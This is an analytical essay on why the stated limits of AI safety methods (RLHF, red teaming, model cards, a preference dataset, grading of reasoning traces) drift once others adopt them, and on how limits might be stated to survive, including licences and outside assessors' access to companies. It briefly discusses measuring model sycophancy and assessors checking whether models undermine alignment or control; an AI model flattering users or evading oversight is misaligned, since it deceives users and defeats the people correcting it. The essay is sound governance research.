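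| Model cards | Toxicity classifier "Not intended for fully automated moderation" | Sample card in the 2018 paper | Use | The filtering was; knowledge of the warning is unclear | The DeepMind researchers who did the filtering | Filtered models handled text about marginalised groups worse |
| Reasoning traces | Avoid strong pressure on traces | Two papers from 2025 | Conditions | No | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI found little damage; the effect at Anthropic is unclear |

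There is no evidence in any of the six cases that a company read a limit and secretly defied it. OpenAI reported the most clearly deliberate departure, its choice of raters, in its own paper.

Six cases can't settle which cause matters most. Each was chosen because both a written limit and a later adoption are documented, so the cases can't show how often methods drift. With six proposed causes for six cases, it is also easy to find a plausible explanation for each case. It therefore helps to look, for each cause, for a case it doesn't explain, because a cause that seemed to explain everything would probably also predict drift in methods that never drifted.

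### The cheap part spreads and the costly part doesn't

Many safety methods combine a procedure that gets results with a safeguard that limits the damage. A company benefits from the procedure immediately, but the safeguard takes time and money and often protects people other than the company paying for it. A company that drops the safeguard can launch sooner, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same, even if nobody intends harm.

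In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) think companies build the collection of customers' preferences for RLHF into their chatbots because collecting people's preferences in an accountable and transparent way is difficult and expensive. They offer no evidence from inside a company for that motive, but using chatbots is clearly cheaper. OpenAI had to hire and instruct contractors for InstructGPT, while ChatGPT's users click a thumbs-up button for free.

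A safety measure can also attract companies because they can do well on it without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* contains the best numerical evidence for this, although it concerns safety benchmarks, standard tests that give a model a safety score. The researchers first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. To calculate it, they put the test results on a common scale and used the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models, about 71% of the total.

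They then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. The correlation ranges from −100% for reversed orders to 100% for identical ones.

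| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not applying stereotypes | −37.3% |
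| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and the first three benchmarks correlated with them about as strongly. About half of the safety benchmarks showed this pattern. A developer can raise its score on them by training a larger model, which it probably planned to do anyway.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. For example, the more capable models were more sycophantic, but GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o after OpenAI trained it against sycophancy. The correlations also can't show why a developer chose to report a particular test.

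The paper also compares more directly how limits survive in two fields. In both, researchers set norms for how to use a test, to stop people from passing off capability gains as safety gains. In work on detecting inputs unlike the training data, researchers commonly follow the norm of comparing methods on the same model. In work on image recognition under blur and noise, early papers proposed measures that corrected for general ability, but later work moved to measures that track ability more closely. The paper predicts strong pressure to break such norms when a measure is popular and developers can raise it just by making models more capable. This plausibly explains why the norm held better in the first field, but the paper doesn't test it.

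Commercial reward explains much less about the Direct Preference Optimization paper. Rafailov and colleagues were publishing a training method, not selling a chatbot. Training the model to imitate the chosen replies saved them from collecting demonstrations, which would have been just as tempting if nobody could profit from the result.

### Adopting a practice in order to be trusted

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why many organisations have elaborate official procedures that seem to have little effect on their daily work. They argued that society comes to regard certain practices as proper and rational, and that an organisation that adopts them gains trust and money whether or not they improve its work. They called these shared beliefs "myths" because people assume the practices are valuable without checking the results.

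A practice adopted for this reason can get in the way of the work, and close inspection would then only expose the inconsistencies between the two. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations avoid this by keeping the official practice while letting the work vary with practical needs, which they called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and inspect as little as possible. Meyer and Rowan's example is hospitals, which define their task as treating patients rather than curing them and try to ignore information on cure rates.

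Decoupling depends on what they called a logic of confidence, in which employees and outsiders assume everyone is acting in good faith. They did not regard this as fraud, because employees often work hard behind the scenes to make things run well, even if that means ignoring the official procedure.

They expected all this mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but a school's output is much harder to assess. AI safety is more like the school, because nobody can inspect a model for harm it has not yet done.

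Similarly, the managers in *Organization Matters* kept red teaming as an official practice but stopped a red team's test of a weather forecasting system. Some model cards may be sparse for the same reason, if their authors filled in a template because responsible developers are expected to publish a card.

Spelda and Stritecky make a related argument about the whole industry. They draw on security studies, where "securitisation" includes the routines and public statements that institutions use to manage unease about a threat. They argue that RLHF and red teaming help companies build products but can't guarantee the products' safety, yet safety practices based on these methods changed the public image of AI safety and made companies' claims acceptable.

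Their evidence consists mainly of company announcements, earlier research and President Biden's 2023 executive order. They read the order as accepting alignment and red teaming as sufficient for AI safety, which goes too far because the order also told agencies to write testing guidelines and required some developers to hand over test results. They didn't survey the public, so their account of how the public sees AI safety is an interpretation.

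They also noticed that companies tacitly admit the shortcomings of current methods and announce research programmes to fix them. Meyer and Rowan thought promises of reform were only a partial solution, because promising a proper arrangement later makes the present one look illegitimate. AI companies seem to have lost less legitimacy through such promises than this argument would predict, perhaps because people expect less from a new field than from an established institution such as a hospital.

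*Safetywashing* lists public relations as one of three sources of misleading safety claims and describes it as strongest under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. The other two are the reputation of safety teams, whose work people label as safety research by default, and researchers' desire to please funders. These are observations about the field that the paper doesn't test.

OpenAI trusted the wrong evidence when it launched the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Decoupling doesn't explain this case, because the company's evaluation results affected the launch, and they would not have if the evaluations had been only for show.

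### Moving a method to a new setting

Computer scientists value tools that work anywhere. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe this portability as a strength that becomes a weakness when the goal is social. An algorithm that sorts cases into two groups can predict who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee. The same software can serve all three purposes, but its mistakes have different consequences. An employer who wrongly shortlists an applicant has to hold an extra interview, while a court that wrongly classifies a defendant as dangerous may keep that person in jail.

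The portability trap is the failure to understand that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. It can happen even when a system moves from one court to another, because local concerns about fairness differ. Fitting a system closely to one setting helps avoid the trap but makes the system harder to reuse.

The trap explains the drift of the Helpful and Harmless dataset well. Anthropic collected the pairs to train a reward model, but nothing in the file format showed that many of the chosen replies were unfit to imitate. Perspective's toxicity scores are another example. Jigsaw built them to help human moderators, and DeepMind's researchers used them to filter text automatically.

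A safety measure can fall into the trap too. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always states confidence c and is right a share a of the time, the score is:

Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first part measures calibration, while the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose model A is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Model B is 95% confident and right 90% of the time. It is slightly overconfident but gets a better score, about 0.09, because it is more accurate. *Safetywashing* explains that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model but is highly misleading across models. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy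 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 20.1% for an error measure based on the first part alone.

Selbst and colleagues describe another error, the framing trap, which occurs when designers leave out the people around a system. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups. A judge follows every recommendation for the first group but detains a quarter of those the tool would release in the second. The court then releases 60% of the first group and 45% of the second, although the tool's recommendations show no gap. Someone can accurately advertise the tool as fair and still mislead people about whether the court is fair. This resembles drift in conditions, where a method's results depend on what people around it do.

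RLHF moved further from its original setting than any other method. Spelda and Stritecky point out that its reward model originally replaced human judges within a particular simulated environment, whereas a chatbot has to answer questions about almost anything. But RLHF's proposers made this move themselves and tested it in stages on text continuation, summarisation and instructions. Moving a method to a new setting is therefore not enough to count as drift.

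Red teaming doesn't fit the portability trap very well. The 2022 papers that proposed it for language models were about chatbots producing harmful text, and companies mostly used it to test for that. In some cases, though, people's confidence in the results changed.

### Names that many people can agree on

The term "red teaming" is vague, so companies, regulators and researchers can all support it while imagining different exercises. Once the term is popular, a company that runs a short, narrow test can call it red teaming and benefit from trust that more careful teams have earned.

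*Safetywashing* shows how quickly a term can lose its original meaning. "Scalable oversight" meant supervising AI systems whose actions people can't fully evaluate. According to the paper, researchers increasingly use it to describe giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning and improving their mathematics. This work can be good, but it doesn't necessarily help people supervise systems they don't understand.

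"Alignment" has a similar problem. Developers often measure it by asking which answers people prefer, including answers to requests for code or copy-editing. People prefer competent answers, so a model that writes better code also looks better aligned. The paper connects this to the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names. A company can report progress on both capability and alignment when the two tests largely measure the same thing.

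Vague wording also made the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card harder to resolve, because people could disagree about what counted as deployment.

Vagueness can't explain what happened with reasoning traces. The proposers hedged about how much pressure was acceptable, but developers had adopted a simpler rule and understood it. Anthropic and OpenAI both recognised their errors when they found them.

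### Confidence at a distance

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance, argued that people's confidence in a technology varies with their distance from the research behind it. The people who produce the knowledge have doubts because they know how much judgement went into it. People who are committed to the technology but only use it have the fewest doubts, and outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise have the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

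The many papers that cite Anthropic's dataset but don't discuss its proposers' caveat about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may be an example. People who only read about the data were more likely to miss that caveat. Laws that mention red teaming or model cards without stating what they can't show may be another example, although it's hard to tell from such an omission how certain the drafters were.

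*Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) reports a similar pattern in surveys from several countries, where overconfidence was highest among people with an intermediate level of scientific knowledge. It measures overconfidence by comparing how often people answered science questions wrongly with how often they chose "don't know". If two people each get five out of ten questions right, the one who gets four wrong and chooses "don't know" once is more overconfident than the one who chooses "don't know" five times. The study doesn't test MacKenzie's idea, because knowing some general science is different from using a technology that someone else developed.

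Lahsen disputes the certainty trough, drawing on interviews and observation among climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. Several groups contribute to a climate model, so it is hard to say who produces it and who only uses it. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to see their models' shortcomings. Working closely with a technology can make people attached to it as well as aware of its faults.

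Both objections apply to AI. The outside auditors who read 4,200 of Anthropic's conversations documented faults that the original paper had described only in general terms. Distance also doesn't easily explain OpenAI's announcement that it was making InstructGPT the default, because OpenAI had developed the method itself. Ouyang and colleagues even drifted between careful and broader claims within a single paper.

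### Rules that organisations mean to keep

Some drift happens without a motive. Meyer and Rowan cite earlier research finding that the parts of an organisation are often only loosely connected, so employees break rules and leave decisions unimplemented. They use these findings mainly to question the assumption that official procedures control what people do. They didn't study organisations that tried hard to follow their own rules and failed.

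Simple arithmetic explains why such failures are likely in a large organisation. If each of m teams independently follows a rule correctly with probability q, the chance that at least one breaks it is:

1 − q^m

Suppose 200 teams each set up one training task, and each has a 99% chance of keeping reasoning traces away from the grader. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A company could be very careful by ordinary standards and still expect to break the rule. In practice mistakes may not be independent, because several teams might copy the same faulty code. That would make a completely clean result more likely, but a mistake would affect more tasks.

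The accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI fits this explanation best. Redwood's guess that many teams at Anthropic had worked in parallel matches the example. OpenAI searched for its own errors, which it would have had little reason to do if it kept the rule only for show. But the evidence comes from two companies' disclosures, and companies that never looked for such errors have nothing to disclose.

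The explanation doesn't work for the Helpful and Harmless dataset. MosaicML and the researchers who trained on the chosen replies had made no rule against doing so, and there is no sign that they tried to follow Anthropic's advice and failed.

### When a departure improves the method

Researchers who study health programmes have long argued about whether adopters should follow the proposers' instructions exactly. Those who favour fidelity fear that each local change weakens whatever made a treatment work in trials. Those who favour adaptation reply that a treatment that doesn't fit a clinic's patients or staff will fail there or go unused. Stirman and colleagues' scheme takes a middle position, because it doesn't treat every change as a fault.

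Researchers who study innovation view change even more favorably. In his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers used the term "re-invention" for changes that users make while adopting something new. He concluded that innovations people can re-invent tend to spread faster and last longer. If so, a safety method that nobody may alter could stay exactly as its designers intended but have little influence.

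The history of RLHF supports the case for adaptation. The 2017 advice to keep collecting feedback throughout training was reasonable for an agent learning Pong but wrong as a general rule. Researchers who had treated it as binding would have made their work harder with no benefit.

Bianchi and colleagues also improved on their source material by keeping Anthropic's questions and replacing the bad replies. Anwar and colleagues' training on reasoning traces may turn out to be another improvement, though they have tested it only in research settings.

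A proposer's description can also become outdated. ANLI, a test of reasoning about text, was built from examples that fooled the best models of its day. *Safetywashing* reports that scores on it now have an 81.5% correlation with general capability, and suggests that such tests may once have measured something separate from general capability. Someone who followed the original instructions for such a test could now draw the wrong conclusion.

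These examples are a strong argument against treating every limit as permanent, but a weaker defence of adopters in general, because we mostly know about successful adaptations from people who tested and published them. A company that dropped a safeguard and got a worse model would have little reason to write a paper about it. The researchers in the successful cases could also check whether the change had done harm, and their checks were much stronger than OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update.

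### What the proposers contributed

Proposers sometimes make their methods' limits easy to miss. The title of Anthropic's 2022 paper begins "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant", but the warning that its harmlessness data are a poor guide to good behaviour is in a footnote. The dataset's label "chosen" is worse, because anyone who hasn't read how the workers made their choices will probably misunderstand it. OpenAI opened its InstructGPT announcement with the improvements and put the limits further down. The 2020 warning that shared red teaming could create a false sense of security was also a footnote.

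One possible cause of this habit is that researchers want people to use their work. Another is the professional culture that Selbst and colleagues describe, in which the most portable tool seems the most skilful and elegant. Proposers who release code or data in a general form are following that culture as much as the adopters who reuse what they release.

They may also worry that nobody will listen if they emphasise what they don't know. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of infectious disease modellers, quotes one who wanted policymakers to rely on a model while understanding that it is, strictly speaking, wrong. The modeller called this "quite a hard trick to pull off". Another feared that policymakers might ignore important advice if modellers were too open about its uncertainty. AI safety researchers trying to persuade a company to adopt a new method face a similar choice, but interviews with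 disease modellers can't show how they make it.

In several cases the proposer and the adopter were the same company. OpenAI helped develop RLHF, made it the default and later trained ChatGPT on users' ratings. Google employees proposed model cards, and Google published a card three weeks late. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the warning about reasoning traces before their companies disclosed having graded some. Ignorance is a poor explanation when the limit was already in the company's own publications. Still, the people who launched a product may never have read those publications, or the people who wrote them may have left, as Christiano had.

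But a limit sometimes survived better when the method's designers and adopters worked at the same company. Anthropic soon stopped relying on human harmlessness labels to train its main models, while outsiders kept training models to imitate the replies those labels marked as chosen. OpenAI also followed Ziegler's warning when it trained InstructGPT, three years before the ChatGPT update.

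## Stating a limit so that it survives adoption

Most adopters never meet a method's proposers, so what they know about its limits depends on what the proposers wrote and where they put it. A company loses nothing by ignoring a limitations section, but breaking a licence or a law can be expensive, at least in theory. Studies of how well each option works come from different fields (several of the best are from medicine) and measure different outcomes, so they support only a rough ranking.

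### In the paper

Machine learning researchers often know of more limitations than they publish. For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed or surveyed 24 machine learning researchers and six specialists in neighbouring fields. More than half raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One listed only three or four per paper, partly to avoid admitting too many to reviewers. Another had left out limitations that could matter to society because other papers in the field didn't mention such things. Several said they had played down or omitted the limits on where their methods work, which adopters most need to know, because reviewers like general results.

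Most of the participants had volunteered through social media, so they were probably more interested in limitations than their colleagues. The team used their feedback to develop a worksheet for finding and describing limitations. People thought of more limitations when they first went over the decisions they had made, such as which data to use. When they started from a list of common limitations, they focused too narrowly on the examples. There is early evidence that the worksheet makes researchers more willing to discuss limitations, but the study didn't look at whether people who later used their methods paid attention to those limitations.

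In 2022, Smith and colleagues knew of no major machine learning venue that required a limitations section. The Association for Computational Linguistics has since required one at its main conference and doesn't count it towards the page limit. This removes two reasons for leaving limitations out, but a required section can still be useless. Earlier work that Smith and colleagues cite found that researchers often use the section to beg reviewers' forgiveness, or mention a limitation only to dismiss it.

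### In the abstract, the press release and the summary

Many people who hear about a paper never get as far as its limitations section. The best test of whether a caveat survives retelling is a trial of health news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to four groups:

- 89 received no suggested changes.
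- 64 had their headline and main claim matched to the strength of the evidence.
- 79 gained an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.
- 80 had both changes.

About 15% of the news stories in the groups assigned a statement included such a caveat, compared with 10% in the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance. But press officers didn't always make the suggested changes, and some in the other groups added caveats themselves. When Adams and colleagues compared the press releases as published, about 20% of news stories included the caveat if the press release had one, and none did if it didn't. This second comparison isn't randomized, and press officers who choose to include caveats may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that journalists almost never add a missing caveat and usually drop one that is there.

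Caveats didn't seem to reduce news coverage. An earlier observational study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), had found no sign that they did either. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that press releases became more careful about causal claims after researchers drew attention to overstatement, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the attention caused the change.

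AI researchers' fear that caveats will lose them readers may therefore be exaggerated. But a journalist only has to find a cautious story interesting, whereas an adopter may have to give up something useful because of the caveat.

Caveats can also get lost when chatbots summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26–73% of cases, and most of the models overgeneralised even when told to be accurate. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten are now out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

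Designers can help a limit survive adoption by stating it in the same sentence as the claim. "These comparisons can train a reward model to recognise the worse of two harmful replies" is harder to overstate than "these comparisons make assistants harmless" with a caveat ten pages later.

### In the documentation

People who download a model or dataset may never open its paper, but they usually see the download page. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined 132 model documents, including 102 model cards. Only 32% gave any situation in which people should not use the model. Forty-five of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its key points, so readers would have to open the paper to find any limits stated only there.

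Even a prominent warning can have unexpected effects. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covering 16 drugs or drug classes. Warnings about a particular drug often reduced its use considerably. When the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, they mostly prescribed less of the drug, and monitoring increased only slightly and inconsistently. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing to other groups too.

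The most disputed case began in 2003, when the FDA started warning that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) studied records from 11 American health plans in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was below its earlier trend by about 31% among adolescents and about 15% among older adults, whom the warnings didn't cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, rose by about 22% among adolescents. Completed suicides didn't change measurably. Critics objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts.

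A later review by Soumerai and colleagues (2024), *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, covered 11 studies with strong designs and found less treatment for depression, more poisonings and more suicide deaths. Soumerai also worked on the 2014 study, so the two aren't fully independent.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI. Doctors are licensed, can be sued and get their warnings from a regulator with legal authority. None of this applies to someone who downloads a dataset, and there are no prescription records from which researchers could measure the response. The pattern seems more likely to carry over. Many doctors who were asked to do something laborious did something easier instead, and AI developers have the same temptation. For developers, though, the easiest response may be to keep using the method and skip the safeguard.

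### In a licence

A licence turns a limit into a legal condition. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) allow free use of a model or its code except for listed purposes, and anyone who passes on a modified version must keep the restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 40,000 software and model repositories had such licences by the end of 2023. This shows that many developers are willing to attach restrictions, but not whether users obey them.

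Little enforcement is publicly documented. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised. But anyone could download the model, so Meta had few ways to stop it. Days later, Meta announced an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

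Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it doesn't, a developer will find it harder to enforce a licence against someone who never agreed to it.

The usual restrictions also fit many stated limits poorly. They prohibit harmful purposes such as discrimination or disinformation, and wouldn't cover a technical mistake by someone with good intentions. Anthropic released the Helpful and Harmless dataset under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use, so developers who trained a chatbot to imitate the dataset's worst replies didn't breach the licence.

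### In the software

Proposers can build a limit into the tools instead of telling people about it. Bhat and colleagues tried a mild version of this with DocML, an extension for the notebook program in which many data scientists write code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, with a description of what belongs in each, and flags empty sections before the user exports the card.

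They tested it on 16 people, eight with the tool and eight without. Everyone received a poor model card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks that involved improving it. Three people with the tool wrote something about ethics, compared with nobody in the other group. If the tool had made no difference and three of the 16 were always going to write about ethics, the chance that all three would be in the tool's group is:

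(8 × 7 × 6) / (16 × 15 × 14) = 10%

The result is encouraging but weak. The tool also didn't help people find mistakes. The researchers planted three in each card, and the group with the tool corrected nine in total, compared with ten in the other group. The researchers say a laboratory study can't properly test the effect of reminders, because both groups had just learned about model cards.

The evidence for defaults is stronger, and it also comes from medicine. *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record* (Patel, Day and colleagues, 2016) reports on a Pennsylvania health system that changed its software to prescribe the cheaper generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box to refuse it. The share of generic prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98%. Most of these doctors probably had no strong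 wish to prescribe the branded drug, whereas an engineer who needs example replies and has 160,000 free ones available has a better reason to override a default.

A default can still prevent honest mistakes. Anthropic could have called the two columns in its harmlessness files "worse" and "less bad" instead of "rejected" and "chosen". The change would have required no extra work, and few people would knowingly train a model to imitate responses labeled "less bad".

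Automated checks help organisations that want to follow a rule but might break it by accident. OpenAI's scan for graded reasoning traces was such a check. But if the code is open, anyone who finds a check inconvenient can delete it.

### In a contract with outside assessors

All of these options leave the adopter to police itself. An outside assessor can check for missing safeguards, but only if the contract lets the assessor inspect the safeguards and report its findings.

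METR, the non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model before their release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" either model. The tests were informal pilots under a confidentiality agreement. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. This is a good example of a stated limit because METR itself told the public how little its involvement proved.

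Anthropic has since loosened its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report on behalf of METR. They saw only the internal version, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review, although it did neither.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories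 set beforehand, and it decides what falls into each category.

The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers know this because METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

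Although the company controlled the evidence, the verdict wasn't wholly favourable. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviews can also lead a company to change what it publishes. In May, after reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

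METR runs on donations but still depends on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's review of it could offer less access next time.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and have already caused a dispute. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, including during training and use inside OpenAI.

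In September, Sam Altman pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it didn't meet the pledge, but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to act.

By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the narrower access might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models would act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI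 called this a mischaracterisation. With the pilot still running, outsiders can't tell who is right.

Apollo Research insisted on a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". By contrast, when the red team for a Chinese weather system had to stop testing, this became public only because a tester later spoke to researchers anonymously. An assessor's right to describe what it couldn't see may be the most valuable contract term for preventing drift. Without it, a company could cite an assessment of one stage of training as if it covered the whole model.

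### In law

A law can bind companies that would never agree to a voluntary assessment. It still has to define who is covered, and companies may have a say in that. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

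The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided that it doesn't apply.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar weak point. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they leave the company to make the first judgement about whether it needs an independent evaluator.

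Laws that require companies to publish reports have the same difficulty. A regulator can easily check that a report exists, but can check whether the company observed a method's limits only if those limits are stated precisely.

### The dataset warning, rewritten

Anthropic's warning about the Helpful and Harmless dataset already names the use it rules out. The data are for training preference or reward models and are "not meant for supervised training of dialogue agents". But the warning covers the helpfulness replies as well, and it doesn't explain what is wrong with the harmlessness ones or how anyone could check for a breach. A more useful version might read:

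> **Developers should not train a model to imitate the "chosen" replies in the harmlessness files.** Workers picked the worse of two replies, so "chosen" means only that the other reply was worse, and many chosen replies are harmful too. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model. Supervised fine-tuning data that contains replies from these files breaches this limit. Before a model is released, someone who didn't assemble the data should search it for these replies and report the result in the model card. Developers may use a filtered version if two people independently read 300 of its chosen replies, picked at random, and neither finds one that is harmful or fails to address the request. They should publish the 300 replies and the definition of harm they used.

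The ban now covers only the harmlessness files, so developers can still imitate the helpfulness replies. It would also allow Bianchi and colleagues' approach of keeping Anthropic's questions and writing new answers. Rafailov and colleagues would have had to leave out the harmlessness replies when they prepared their starting model.

Knowing the reason for the warning lets readers judge cases it doesn't mention. For example, someone who wants to use the replies as examples in a prompt, rather than for training, can work out that this is a bad idea too. The search takes little effort because the files are public, and a developer can automate it. Outsiders can't run it on private training data, so they have to rely on the model card unless an assessor has access.

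The last part of the rewritten warning tells an adopter how to justify departing from the stated limit. If a random sample of 300 filtered replies contains no bad ones, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the filtered replies are bad. Chehbouni and colleagues counted nearly nine in ten replies as bad in the original harmlessness data. MosaicML reportedly used a filtered subset, which might have passed or failed this test, and the rewritten warning would have required the company to check.

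### What a firm limit costs

The rewritten warning requires two people to read 300 replies, some of them unpleasant. A company can spare the staff, but a student might give up or choose another dataset. If that dataset has worse faults that nobody has documented, the warning has made things worse. Licences can put people off too. RAILs don't meet the standard definition of open source, which forbids restrictions on fields of use, so an organisation that accepts only open-source software can't use anything released under a RAIL.

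The numbers are another problem, because 300 replies and zero failures look more scientific than they are. Suppose a very good filter leaves only 0.5% bad replies. The chance that a sample of 300 contains none is:

0.995^300 ≈ 22%

The developer would fail the test more than three times out of four, even though the filtered data is far better than the original. Allowing one or two bad replies would make the test easier to pass, but no experiment shows what share of bad replies makes a chatbot dangerous. Readers also disagree about what counts as bad, as the auditors' labels showed. A developer who wanted to pass could choose two lenient readers, which is why the warning includes a request for the sample and the definition of "bad".

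It is better for proposers to give a number and admit that it is a guess than to ask adopters to check the data "carefully". The vaguer request would be more honest about what anyone knows, but nobody could show that an adopter had failed to meet it.

Limits can also outlast the reasons for them. A researcher interviewed by Smith and colleagues opposed speculative warnings on these grounds, comparing them to advice for pregnant women that lasted some 75 years before anyone tested it and found no risk.

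Medicine has at least one good example of a warning that came with a way to remove it. In 2009, the FDA put its strongest type of warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of serious psychiatric side effects. It also required a trial to find out whether the drug was to blame. The trial, known as EAGLES, involved about 8,000 smokers and found no significant increase in such side effects (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016). The FDA removed the warning in 2016, but over those seven years it may have put some people off a drug that would have helped them quit.

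AI methods change much faster than that, and nobody has the FDA's power to order a trial. The proposers may have moved to other jobs by the time a limit needs revising. They can partly make up for this by putting a review date on the warning and specifying what evidence would justify lifting it, in enough detail that a stranger could collect that evidence.
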